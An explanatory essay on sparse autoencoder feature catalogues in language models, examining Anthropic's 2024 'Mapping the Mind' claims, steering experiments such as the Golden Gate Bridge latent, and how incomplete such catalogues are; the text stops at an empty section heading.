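# "Mapping the mind" claims and the incompleteness of feature catalogues in language models

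## What is a feature, and how is a catalogue of features made?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Engineers choose its architecture and training data, but it acquires its knowledge through training, which adjusts billions of numbers. The engineers cannot tell what the model has learned by reading those numbers, so interpretability researchers look for other ways to find out. In May 2024 the AI company Anthropic announced, under the title "Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model", that its researchers had extracted millions of "features" from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models, and called the result a rough conceptual map. How much of the model such a map covers depends on what a feature is and how researchers compile the catalogue.

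### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and processes them in a stack of layers. At each layer, the model's internal state for one token is a list of numbers called its activations. Just as two numbers locate a point on a sheet of paper, several thousand numbers locate a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer reads from the residual stream, a running sum of all earlier layers' outputs, and adds its own output to it. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the technical paper behind Anthropic's announcement, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) studied the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, partly because its small size reduced the computation needed and partly because they expected to find abstract concepts there.

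Each number in such a list is the activity of one neuron, a single unit of the layer. Some neurons have a plain meaning, such as the neurons in an image classifier that respond to curves, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) mention in *Toy Models of Superposition*. In language models such neurons seem to be rare. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found one neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so someone who saw it become active would learn very little. Researchers call neurons that respond to unrelated things polysemantic. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, describe polysemanticity as one of the obstacles to understanding what happens inside a network.

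The individual numbers in the residual stream have no special status. Elhage and colleagues explain that one could multiply them by an invertible matrix, undo the change in the weights that read from the stream, and get a model that behaves identically but has completely different numbers inside.

Combinations of numbers might still mean something. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words in a model: take the list for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lands near "queen", as if gender had a direction of its own. The linear representation hypothesis generalises this. It holds that a model represents each feature as a direction in its activation space, and that the activations are roughly a sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition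 in Neural Networks*, write it as

$$h(x) \approx \sum_j \rho_j(x)\, w_j$$

where $h(x)$ is the list of activations on input $x$, $\rho_j(x)$ is the value of property $j$, and $w_j$ is the direction for that property. One argument for the hypothesis is that networks consist mostly of linear operations, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a direction in a single step, while other formats would take several layers to decode. That makes directions a convenient format. It does not show that every feature has it.

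On this view, a feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "is written in French". Nobody has a much sharper definition. Elhage and colleagues considered calling any function of the input a feature, but then "cat plus car" would count as much as "cat". Restricting the word to properties that humans understand would exclude any unfamiliar chemistry that a protein-folding model might have learned. They settled on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and conceded that this definition is slightly circular. The vagueness matters because anyone who claims to have catalogued a model's features assumes that there is a fact about what those features are.

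### More directions than dimensions

A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, and a model with several thousand numbers per token presumably represents far more than several thousand concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, the model's features lie along directions that are only nearly perpendicular, which causes some interference between them. The space has room for many more of these directions, because the number that can stay within a fixed small margin of perpendicular to one another grows exponentially with $n$.

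Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, illustrates the mechanism in two dimensions by drawing five features as the spokes of a regular pentagon, 72° apart. If features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, a reading along the direction of feature 1 gives 1 + cos 72°, or about 1.31, instead of 1. Such errors do little harm if they are rare, and they are rare if the features are sparse, meaning that each one is absent from almost all inputs (as most topics are from most sentences).

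Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to store five features in two dimensions, and it learned this arrangement. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

Superposition remains a hypothesis for real language models, and polysemantic neurons alone do not establish it. Shi and colleagues describe two features that are at right angles to each other but turned by 45° against the neuron axes. Both neurons then respond to both features, though the features do not overlap. Bricken and colleagues describe another way neurons can become polysemantic. If a network has only one on-off neuron to predict which of four equally likely tokens comes next, the average loss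 is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82, when the neuron fires for one token. The loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69, when it fires for two, so training favours the neuron that mixes two features.

### The sparse autoencoder

Even if both hypotheses hold, the model does not come with a list of its feature directions. As Levine explains, researchers have to infer from recorded activations alone which directions there are and how strongly each is present on a given token. Mathematicians call this problem dictionary learning. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an approximate method for solving it. It is a small second network that researchers train to reproduce the activations it receives. Its middle layer has many more units than each activation vector has numbers, but only a few units should be active at a time.

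Templeton and colleagues write the activations as $\mathbf{x}$, a list of $D$ numbers, and give the SAE $F$ units. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes one value for each unit $i$:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{enc}}_{i,\cdot} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i\right)$$

The product multiplies each activation by a weight belonging to unit $i$ and adds up the results, which measures how far $\mathbf{x}$ points in the direction of those weights. The bias $b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i$ shifts the total up or down. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, then replaces anything below zero by zero, so that most units drop out of the description of any one token. The second half, the decoder, builds the reconstruction from the units that remain:

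$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = f_1(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_F + \mathbf{c}$$

Each unit $i$ has a direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, and the reconstruction is a fixed offset $\mathbf{c}$ plus a weighted sum of the active units' directions. This form was chosen to match the linear representation hypothesis, apart from the offset. Each unit is called a latent, and the full set of latents is the feature catalogue, or dictionary.

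Training adjusts the weights and biases to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda\big(f_1(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_1\| + \dots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_F\|\big)\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over a large sample of activations. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds an amount for each active latent in proportion to its activity. Its last factor is the length of the latent's direction. Without this factor, training could lower the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged by shrinking all the $f_i$ and lengthening the directions to match. The number $\lambda$ sets how much weight sparsity gets relative to accuracy. Templeton and colleagues set it to 5, a value that is meaningful only relative to how they had rescaled the activations.

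The penalty also biases the values of latents downward. For a single latent with a direction of length 1, and an activation of strength 2 along that direction, the loss is $(2-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest at $f = 2 - \lambda/2$, a little under the true value. Shi and colleagues describe this bias as a known fault of the design that later SAE variants were meant to repair.

### A catalogue of three latents, by hand

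In one example, three features (red, green and blue) share a space with only two dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) also uses this illustration. As in a similar example from Shi and colleagues, the features' directions are 120° apart: red is (1, 0), green is (−0.5, 0.87) and blue is (−0.5, −0.87). The SAE has three latents that use these directions in both encoder and decoder, and every bias is zero.

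A token with red at strength 2 has the activation (2, 0). The encoder's products are 2 for red, −1 for green and −1 for blue. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, and the decoder returns 2 × (1, 0) = (2, 0), a perfect reconstruction. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss is 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

If a token has red at 2 and green at 1, its activation is 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (−0.5, 0.87) = (1.5, 0.87), and the products are 1.5 for red, 0 for green and −1.5 for blue. Only the red latent is active, at 1.5 instead of 2. The reconstruction is (1.5, 0), with a squared error of 0.75 and a loss of 0.75 + 0.15 = 0.90. The green latent stays at zero even though green is present and has an entry in the catalogue.

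| Colours present | Activation | Latents (red, green, blue) | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red 2 | (2, 0) | 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 0 |
| green 2 | (−1, 1.73) | 0, 2, 0 | (−1, 1.73) | 0 |
| blue 2 | (−1, −1.73) | 0, 0, 2 | (−1, −1.73) | 0 |
| red 2, green 1 | (1.5, 0.87) | 1.5, 0, 0 | (1.5, 0) | 0.75 |

Training could find encoder weights that let the SAE rebuild these four tokens exactly, such as (1, 0.58) for red and (0, 1.15) for green. But the squared error for a token with red at 2 and blue at 1 would then be 1, compared with 0.75 under the original weights. No single set of encoder weights recovers every pair of colours correctly, so the best choice depends on which combinations are common in the data. No method can recover the colours when all three are present at equal strength, because their directions cancel and the activation is (0, 0), the same as for a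 token with no colour.

### What the numbers attached to a catalogue mean

Dictionary size is the number of latents, $F$. The researcher sets it before training, so it is not a count of the concepts in the model. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on the same layer of 512 neurons. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had 33,554,432 ($2^{25}$) latents. Not all latents come into use. Templeton and colleagues call a latent dead if it was never active over a sample of 10 million tokens at the end of training, and alive otherwise.

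Sparsity, which researchers write as L0, is the average number of latents active on one token. In the table it is 1, although the tokens contain 1.25 colours on average. Variance explained sets the SAE's errors against the overall spread of the activations:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is the average activation. For the four tokens in the table the squared errors add up to 0.75 and the squared distances from the average to 14.25, so this little SAE explains about 95% of the variance. It does so while missing one of the five occurrences of a colour altogether.

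Many papers, including Anthropic's, call the units of an SAE "features". In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) reserve that word for properties of the input that the model computes, and call the units latents. The distinction matters because an SAE with a million units has a million latents, whatever the model contains. Whether a given latent corresponds to something the model uses is a separate, empirical question. Bricken and colleagues said they were agnostic about whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, though they took the recurrence of similar features in different models as a hint that features are more than a description.

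Latents can differ greatly from the true features even under ideal conditions. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, who drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, generated artificial activations from them, and trained SAEs with exactly 3,200 latents. Two common SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance, yet only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a closely aligned latent. A different design recovered nearly all the directions. With a real language model, though, researchers have no list of true features to check the latents against.

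So far, this section has treated a feature as a direction with a strength, but some features do not seem to fit that description. Engels and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, found that language models' activations for the days of the week lie on a circle in a two-dimensional plane, and that replacing the contents of such planes changed the models' answers on two sets of templated questions. A feature that varies along a curve or surface is called a feature manifold. An SAE can only use straight directions, so it has to approximate the circle with several latents. Leask and colleagues mention a cluster of latents for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, whose joint activity traces the cycle of weekdays. Researchers still dispute what such circles mean, because a circle can also arise when a layer compresses several correlated features that each have an ordinary direction.

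### How a latent gets its label

After training, each latent has a number but no name. The latent that Anthropic's researchers labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" is number 31164353 in their largest SAE. To name a latent, researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages on which the latent is most active, and look for what those passages have in common. Templeton and colleagues used the top 20 passages.

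Because there are millions of latents, researchers also use a language model for this reading. In Anthropic's procedure, Claude 3 Opus, a larger model from the same family, read passages and wrote an explanation of the latent, then used the explanation to predict how active the latent would be on passages it had not seen. Explanations were scored by how well they predicted this activity, and those for 100 randomly chosen latents scored significantly better on average than those for 100 randomly chosen neurons. Most latents also did not duplicate individual neurons. For 82% of a random sample, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent.

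A label formed this way is a hypothesis based mostly on the examples that activate a latent most strongly. Claude 3 Opus also rated, on a scale from 0 to 3, how well the passages that activated a few selected latents matched their labels. The strongest activations of the bridge latent were nearly all references to the bridge, while weaker ones included other monuments and similar bridges. Templeton and colleagues had more difficulty measuring whether the latent becomes active every time a text mentions the bridge, because it is hard to generate texts about a concept without bias. As a basic check, they gave the model the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, and the bridge latent had the highest average activity of all latents in each language.

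## What did Anthropic say it had mapped in 2024, and what did it say was missing?

The Golden Gate Bridge latent comes from an experiment Anthropic published on 21 May 2024, in a long technical paper and a short announcement for general readers. Eight months earlier, its researchers had shown that an SAE could find readable latents in a single-layer language model. Nobody knew whether the method would work on a model of commercial size, since large models can behave differently from small ones and require far more computation. In the announcement, Anthropic compared scaling up to going from a backyard bottle rocket to a Saturn V.

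### One layer, three catalogues

Templeton and colleagues studied Claude 3 Sonnet, the medium-sized model in Anthropic's range. They used the version that customers were using, which had been fine-tuned from a text predictor into an assistant. They did not disclose its exact size. They recorded its activations only in the residual stream of the middle layer, while it processed text similar to part of its original training data. This data included no images and none of the question-and-answer dialogues that Anthropic uses for fine-tuning.

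They trained three SAEs on these activations. The computation needed to train an SAE grows with the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps, so the researchers had to choose how to divide a given amount of computation between the two. They tried many combinations and found that the lowest loss they could reach followed an approximate power law, with each tenfold increase in computation cutting the loss by roughly the same fraction. They then used this trend to choose the number of steps for the largest SAE.

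In all three SAEs, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance. The share of dead latents differed much more. The last column of this table follows from the other two:

| Dictionary size | Dead latents | Latents left alive |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
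| 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 11.7 million |

The largest catalogue is 32 times the size of the smallest but has only about 11 times as many live latents. Nearly 22 million of its latents never became active in the test. The live ones are very specialised. Fewer than 300 of the 11.7 million are active at a time, so the average live latent responds to less than one token in 39,000.

Latents were counted as dead if they stayed inactive throughout a sample of 10 million tokens. A latent that works perfectly but responds to something that turns up only once in 100 million tokens would have a chance of about $e^{-0.1}$, or 90%, of being counted as dead. Some of the 22 million latents counted as dead may be like this. But Templeton and colleagues expected that better training could reduce the number of dead latents, so they presumably saw many of them as wasted capacity.

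Anthropic's "millions of features" is therefore correct with or without the dead latents, but without them the catalogue has about 12 million entries. People at Anthropic have also given other numbers. Chris Olah, who led the research, spoke of roughly 10 million, according to Deccan Herald's *AI's black boxes just got a little less mysterious*. A year later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the company had found "over 30 million features" in Claude 3 Sonnet. That matches the number of latents the researchers chose before training, about two thirds of which turned out to be dead.

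### What the latents responded to

Among the live latents, Templeton and colleagues found ones for cities, countries, famous people, chemical elements, fields of science and programming syntax. Many responded to the same concept in different languages. They also responded to it in images, which is more surprising because the SAEs were trained only on text. The bridge latent activated on a photograph of the bridge, and a latent for software backdoors also activated on images of hidden cameras.

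The code-error latent shows more clearly how abstract an entry can be. The researchers first saw it respond to a Python function that had "rihgt" in place of "right". It also responded to similar bugs in C and Scheme. To test whether it was simply detecting spelling mistakes, they tried the misspelling in English prose, and it stayed inactive. It did respond to other mistakes in code, such as division by zero and calls that gave a function invalid input. They concluded that it represents a broad variety of code errors, though they suspected that other latents cover other kinds.

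Another latent responds to functions that add numbers. If a program defines a function called "bar", the latent is active on the name "bar" when the function adds but not when it multiplies. It also responds when "bar" only calls a second function that does the adding. The researchers forced this latent to be active while Claude predicted the output of a program that multiplies 1 by 2. Claude answered 3 and explained that the function returns a sum.

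Templeton and colleagues chose their four introductory examples, including the bridge, because they were easy to interpret, and warned that they do not represent the whole catalogue. The examples do show that an SAE can find abstract and readable latents in a commercial model, which had been in doubt.

### How the bridge experiment worked

The addition example is a case of steering, in which researchers set one latent to a value of their choice and watch what the model does. The best-known case used the bridge latent. Templeton and colleagues first split the activations $\mathbf{x}$ into the SAE's reconstruction and the remaining error:

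$$\mathbf{x} = \hat{\mathbf{x}} + \mathbf{e}$$

They then replaced the latent's normal value $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ in the reconstruction with a fixed value $c$, left the error as it was, and let the later layers continue from the result. All the other latents keep their values and the error goes back in, so almost everything cancels and the new activations are

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \big(c - f_i(\mathbf{x})\big)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

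The intervention thus pushes the model's state along one direction, $\mathbf{d}_i$, at every token. For the bridge, the researchers set $c$ to ten times the latent's highest observed value on the SAE's training data.

Claude normally says it has no physical form when asked about it, but with the latent at this setting, it said it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Later that week, Anthropic put the altered model online for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model would suggest that a user with $10 to spend drive across the bridge and pay the toll, and if asked for a love story, it would write about a car that longs to cross the bridge. Anthropic stressed that it had not produced this behavior by secretly instructing the model to play a part or by training it further.

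This is good evidence that the bridge latent was named correctly. The researchers chose the name by reading passages in which the latent was active, then tested the name in conversations where the latent would normally be inactive. If the name had been wrong, there would have been no reason to expect the model to start talking about this particular bridge.

One weakness of the experiment is that Templeton and colleagues typically had to set a latent to values outside its normal range. They suspected that this was because related latents usually become active together, and they were changing only one. At around 100 times the normal maximum, the model tended to produce nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. The experiment therefore shows what a latent does when researchers exaggerate it, and its role in an ordinary conversation could be subtler.

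Steering does not require a catalogue either. The researchers took seven cases in which a latent had already steered the model successfully. For each, they built an alternative direction from the difference between the average activations on one or two examples with the concept and one or two without it. The alternative worked about as well in two cases and failed in the other five. The comparison favours the latents because it only includes cases where they were known to work, and Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that other methods might do as well or better with more examples. They thought the main advantage of a catalogue was that it can reveal concepts nobody had thought to look for.

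The formula contains only one latent, so $\mathbf{x}'$ is the same whether the rest of the catalogue holds a thousand entries or a billion. The bridge demonstration therefore cannot show how much of the model the researchers had mapped.

### What the announcement committed Anthropic to

The announcement contains several descriptions of the result, and they differ a good deal in how much they claim.

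| Wording in the announcement | What Anthropic commits itself to |
|---|---|
| "Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model" | The subject of the map is the model's mind, with no limit to one layer. "Mapping" can describe work in progress. |
| "rough conceptual map of its internal states halfway through its computation" | The map covers one stage of processing, its entries are concepts, and it is approximate. |
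| "first ever detailed look inside a modern, production-grade large language model" | Nobody had done this in such detail for a model of this kind. How much of the model the researchers saw remains open. |
| "identified how millions of concepts are represented" | The latents, or at least millions of them, are concepts that the model has. |
| "every internal state is made by combining features" | Features are enough to build any state the model can be in. |
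| features are "likely to be a faithful part" of how the model represents the world | The latents belong to the model's own workings and are more than a convenient summary. |

The second description fits the experiment best. It includes the layer's position, though only as "halfway through", and "rough" is a fair word for a reconstruction that might miss a third of the variance. The title is much broader and omits the fact that the map covers only one layer. Anthropic was a little more careful on the page for the bridge demonstration, where it put "mind" in quotation marks and wrote that it had begun to map the model's inner workings.

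The claim to be first is mostly about scale. Anthropic acknowledged in the announcement that other groups had already applied similar techniques to models somewhat larger than its own one-layer model. Claude 3 Sonnet was not the only commercial model studied this way for long. Axios' *Shedding light on AI's black box* (August 2024) describes similar work by OpenAI on a layer near the end of GPT-4, with 16 million features. Comparing that number with Anthropic's is not very informative about the two models, since both are dictionary sizes.

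The phrase "millions of concepts" goes further than the evidence. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus score random latents, and they also inspected 50 by hand. In both tests the latents were easier to interpret on average than neurons. But polysemantic neurons are hard to interpret, so a catalogue could do better than them and still contain a large share of latents that match no recognisable concept. The comparison does not measure that share, so it is impossible to say how many of the 12 million live latents are concepts.

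Anthropic based its statement about every internal state on an analogy: features combine neurons as words combine letters, and internal states combine features as sentences combine words. The analogy fairly describes the linear representation hypothesis but not the catalogue Anthropic had built, and a reader could easily conclude that the researchers had found all the features and only had to interpret their combinations. Anthropic also wrote that a few active features could represent any internal state, whereas its SAEs used up to about 300 latents on an average token and still left part of the activations unexplained.

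The evidence for the last phrase in the table comes from steering. Anthropic argued that a latent must do more than accompany a concept in the text, because changing the latent changes the model's behaviour in a matching way. That is a reasonable inference for the latents the researchers steered, but they steered only a small selection out of 12 million, and the word "features" in the announcement isn't limited to those.

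### The gaps that Anthropic acknowledged

Anthropic put most of its reservations in a single paragraph near the end of the announcement. It wrote that the features it had found were "a small subset of all the concepts learned by the model". It said that finding a full set with current techniques would cost too much, since it would take far more computation than training the model had. It also still had to work out how the model uses its features, and to show that the safety-related ones could be used to improve safety.

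"A small subset" is hard to reconcile with a map of the model's mind, unless the map is like early ones that left most of a continent blank. It does fit "rough conceptual map" if "rough" covers missing territory as well as imprecise detail. The announcement included this limitation at the end. *Unlocking AI understanding*, Anthropic's information sheet for businesses, used the same heading about mapping the mind, mentioned "many millions of features" and described the research as being at an early stage, but did not say that most of the model's concepts were probably missing.

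Templeton and colleagues were blunter in the paper, where they said it was quite likely that they were "orders of magnitude short" of all the features, even in the middle layer alone. One sign of this was that their largest catalogue lacked entries for many London boroughs that Claude could name. They had no estimate of the total and did not know how they would recognise a complete set, adding in brackets "if that's even the right frame!" The announcement omits that doubt and makes "a full set of features" sound like something that exists but is too expensive to collect.

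Others at Anthropic have suggested totals. Olah told reporters that the largest models probably contain billions of features, and Amodei thought that even a small model might have a billion or more concepts. If Claude 3 Sonnet had a billion concepts, 12 million live latents would cover about 1% of them, assuming one concept per latent. The researchers themselves had no estimate, so these figures are best read as educated guesses.

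A longer catalogue would not resolve the reservation about how the model uses its latents. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The right answer is Sacramento, and Claude's most likely wrong answer was Albany. They set each active latent to zero in turn and measured how much the model's preference for Sacramento over Albany changed. The five latents with the largest effects represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which look very much like the steps a person would take.

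But a latent's activity on this prompt was a poor guide to its effect on the answer. The Lakers latent affected the answer but ranked only 70th by activity across the prompt. Of the ten most active latents, only three were among the ten with the largest effect. On this prompt and one other that the researchers analysed in full, the correlation between a latent's activity and its effect was only 0.12. Using the catalogue to list the most active latents would therefore have revealed little about how Claude reached its answer. The researchers admitted that the example was somewhat cherry-picked, and they found no interesting intermediate steps when they analysed some other prompts the same way.

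Two statements in Anthropic's announcement seem to contradict each other. Anthropic wrote that features are probably a faithful part of how the model uses its representations, and a few paragraphs later that understanding the representations "doesn't tell us how it uses them". Both can be true if the first means only that a latent has some effect on behaviour. To trace how one latent leads to another and finally to an answer, researchers need what they call circuits, which the catalogue does not contain.

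In the paper, Templeton and colleagues listed several further obstacles that Anthropic left out of the announcement. One is that a model may compute a feature across several layers rather than in a single one, since training does little to favor one arrangement over the other. The residual stream in the middle of the model contains only what earlier layers have contributed to such a feature, so a catalogue made there would capture it only partially. The researchers considered this problem very fundamental. They also expected many features to be in superposition across attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, and a catalogue of the residual stream does not separate those features.

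The most serious obstacle to calling the catalogue a "map" is that the researchers had nothing to check it against, whereas a cartographer can check a map against the coastline. Templeton and colleagues described the loss that an SAE minimises as only a stand-in for interpretability, their actual goal. They could measure precisely how the loss fell as they used more computation, but could not be sure that a lower loss meant a better description of the model.

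The researchers were similarly cautious about the features that drew the most attention, such as those for deception, power-seeking and flattery. A model trained on a vast amount of human writing would be expected to represent all of these. They thought it more important to find out when such features become active, since knowing about lies is different from being able to lie, and both are different from lying. They wrote that their work did not show that any feature was useful for safety.

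In May 2026 the paper appeared on arXiv, a public archive of research papers, with its original date of 21 May 2024 and an abstract, which the web version had lacked. Most of the abstract covers the successes: the 34 million latents, the languages and images, and the steering. In its last sentence, Templeton and colleagues state that their set of features is incomplete and that they "lack rigorous methods for evaluating whether our features faithfully capture model computations". Both points were already among the limitations in the 2024 text. Anthropic's announcement, however, had called the features a faithful part of how the model represents the world. The researchers had evidence for that in the latents they steered, but no rigorous way to check it for the whole catalogue.

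## How many of the concepts a model knows have an entry in the catalogue?

Nobody has a list of everything Claude 3 Sonnet represents, so nobody can calculate what share the catalogue covers. But researchers can take a family of concepts that Claude clearly knows and look for an entry for each member. Templeton and colleagues did this for several families, including the boroughs of London.

### The borough test

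To look for a concept, the researchers gave Claude a short phrase ending in the concept's name, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and kept the five latents most active on the last token. Claude wrote a description of each latent from the passages that activated it. A person then read the descriptions and judged whether any identified the concept, or some part of it, as the main thing the latent responded to.

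The wording of a latent's description could decide whether it counted as an entry for a concept. A latent for mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Richard Feynman did not count as an entry for Feynman, but one for mid-20th-century physicists, "especially" Feynman, only just counted.

Claude could list all the London boroughs when asked and could name dozens of streets in many of them. The largest SAE had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs, so roughly 13 of the 32 had no entry.

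The 60% figure is rough because the test can err in both directions. It might have missed a borough's latent because the latent was only the sixth most active, or because Claude described it too vaguely for the rater to recognise. Vague descriptions are a realistic problem. Liu and Deng (2026) argue in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that descriptions written this way are often broad summaries of whatever the passages have in common. The rule about parts of a concept could instead have raised the figure, since a latent for a single neighbourhood would presumably have counted as an entry for its borough.

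### What a missing entry means

Templeton and colleagues took the missing boroughs as a sign that Claude has many more features than they had found. That is plausible, but it assumes that Claude has a separate feature for each borough, and Claude could name a borough without one. It could represent Bexley as a London district, in the south-east, on the edge of the city, with no direction for Bexley itself, in which case the SAE has not missed a feature.

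Even if Claude does have a direction for Bexley, the SAE might approximate it with several broader latents. The researchers pointed this out themselves, and warned that a concept without an entry can still be present in the reconstructed activations. In their example, a latent for large non-capital cities and a latent for places in New York state would together specify New York City. (Buffalo arguably fits too, so the combination may need a third latent.)

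A thousand broad latents make almost 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples, so combinations could in principle specify far more concepts than the catalogue has entries. In practice, many of these combinations identify a concept poorly. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) examines this with SAEs for embeddings of photographs and Yelp reviews. Adding a latent to a combination removes wrong examples, but it can also remove right ones. Suppose one latent responds to a tench in an angler's hands and another to a tench in the water. Hardly any photograph would activate both, so requiring both would miss most photographs of tench.

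Joint specification also does little to help someone look up a concept. If Bexley exists only as a combination of latents, the catalogue has no single entry for it, and researchers cannot watch for it or steer with it the way they did with the Golden Gate Bridge. The borough test does not distinguish this case, in which the information survives, from one in which the SAE lost it.

### How common a concept has to be

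Chemical elements that appeared often in the training data almost always had a latent, while those that appeared rarely or not at all did not. To measure this, the researchers took between 100 and 200 concepts from each of four categories: elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose single-word names with one common meaning and counted how often each appeared in a stand-in for the SAE's training data.

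The count was crude because it included only instances of the name with a space on either side. It therefore counts the verb "lead" as a mention of the metal, and presumably misses every name directly before a comma or full stop.

The result was still surprisingly regular. In each of the three SAEs, a concept became more likely than not to have an entry at a frequency slightly below one over the number of live latents:

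$$p_{50} \approx \frac{1}{N_{\text{alive}}}$$

Here $p_{50}$ is the frequency, per token, at which a concept has an even chance of an entry. The last column of this table applies the rule to the three catalogues:

| Dictionary size | Live latents | Even chance of an entry for a concept seen about |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 1.0 million | once in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4,194,304 | 2.7 million | once in 2.7 million tokens |
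| 33,554,432 | 11.7 million | once in 11.7 million tokens |

A fruit that appears once in 5 million tokens would therefore probably be missing from the two smaller catalogues and present in the largest. The threshold was roughly the same for all four categories. When the researchers rescaled the frequencies by the number of live latents, the curves for the three SAEs nearly coincided.

Accidental matches would be unlikely to produce such a pattern, but they are a real danger when comparing catalogues of different sizes. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares latents with concepts that people had marked in photographs. A larger dictionary has more chances of a lucky match even if it is untrained, so the paper subtracts the score of an untrained SAE. Rarity also mattered in these experiments. Very few of the bird photographs showed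 purple underparts, and the SAE did not learn a latent for them.

Templeton and colleagues speculated that Zipf's law explains the threshold. Under this law, the $n$th most common item in a collection is about $1/n$ as common as the most common one. If an SAE assigns its latents to the most common concepts first, a catalogue with ten times as many live latents will include concepts that are ten times rarer.

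If that is right, a catalogue can seem nearly complete while lacking almost all concepts. Suppose, as an illustration, that there are a billion concepts and that the $n$th most common appears once in $n$ tokens. The largest catalogue's 11.7 million live latents would cover about the most common 1.2%. The $N$ most common concepts would together appear about $\ln N + 0.58$ times per token, which is 16.9 for those in the catalogue and 21.3 for all billion. So someone who looked up each concept they came across in text would find an entry about 79% of the time.

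For the same reason, the figure for London boroughs is not an estimate for the whole model. Boroughs are fairly common in text. The streets Claude could name are much rarer, and there are far more of them.

### Concepts nobody thought to name

The frequency study covered at most 800 concepts, all of them things with one-word names. A text search can count mentions of zinc, but not passages that involve flattery or a hidden motive, because writers can convey these without any particular word. The threshold therefore can't be used to predict whether the catalogue has entries for such concepts, which matter most to people who want to use the catalogue for safety.

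Another problem with starting from a list is that a model may divide up the world differently from the people who wrote the list. Templeton and colleagues cite Othello-GPT, a model of the board game Othello. Researchers initially assumed that it would represent whether black or white had a piece on a given square, but it turned out to represent whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. A coverage test that looked for "black piece on this square" would have found a gap, even though the model represented the board.

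*Position* (2025) recommends SAEs for finding concepts nobody expected, but its concepts are still ones that people can describe in ordinary language. If a model relies on a property that people can't describe, this kind of test cannot show whether the catalogue includes it.

### What a billion latents would cost

By the threshold rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a catalogue with about a billion live latents. The paper also contains enough information for a rough estimate of the cost, although the researchers did not publish this figure themselves:

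1. Going from 12 million live latents to a billion multiplies their number by about 83.
2. If an SAE has to see a concept a fixed number of times to learn it, as the researchers assumed, the training data must also grow by a factor of 83.
3. Since the computation grows with the product of the two, it rises by 83 × 83, or about 7,000 times.

This estimate rests on the paper's assumptions, and the true figure could be higher or lower. In Anthropic's trials, the best number of training steps grew somewhat more slowly than the best number of latents, which would lower the cost of the larger SAE. But the share of dead latents rose as the dictionaries grew, and if it kept rising, a billion live latents would require many billions in total. Either way, the catalogue would cover one layer and have only an even chance of including any particular once-in-a-billion concept.

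These numbers make it easier to see why the researchers thought they were orders of magnitude short of finding all the features, if such a total exists. They suggested two ways to reduce the computation needed. One was to make SAEs more efficient, for instance by dividing them into parts and using only some parts for each input. The other was to learn rare features from fewer examples.

### Catalogues for one subject

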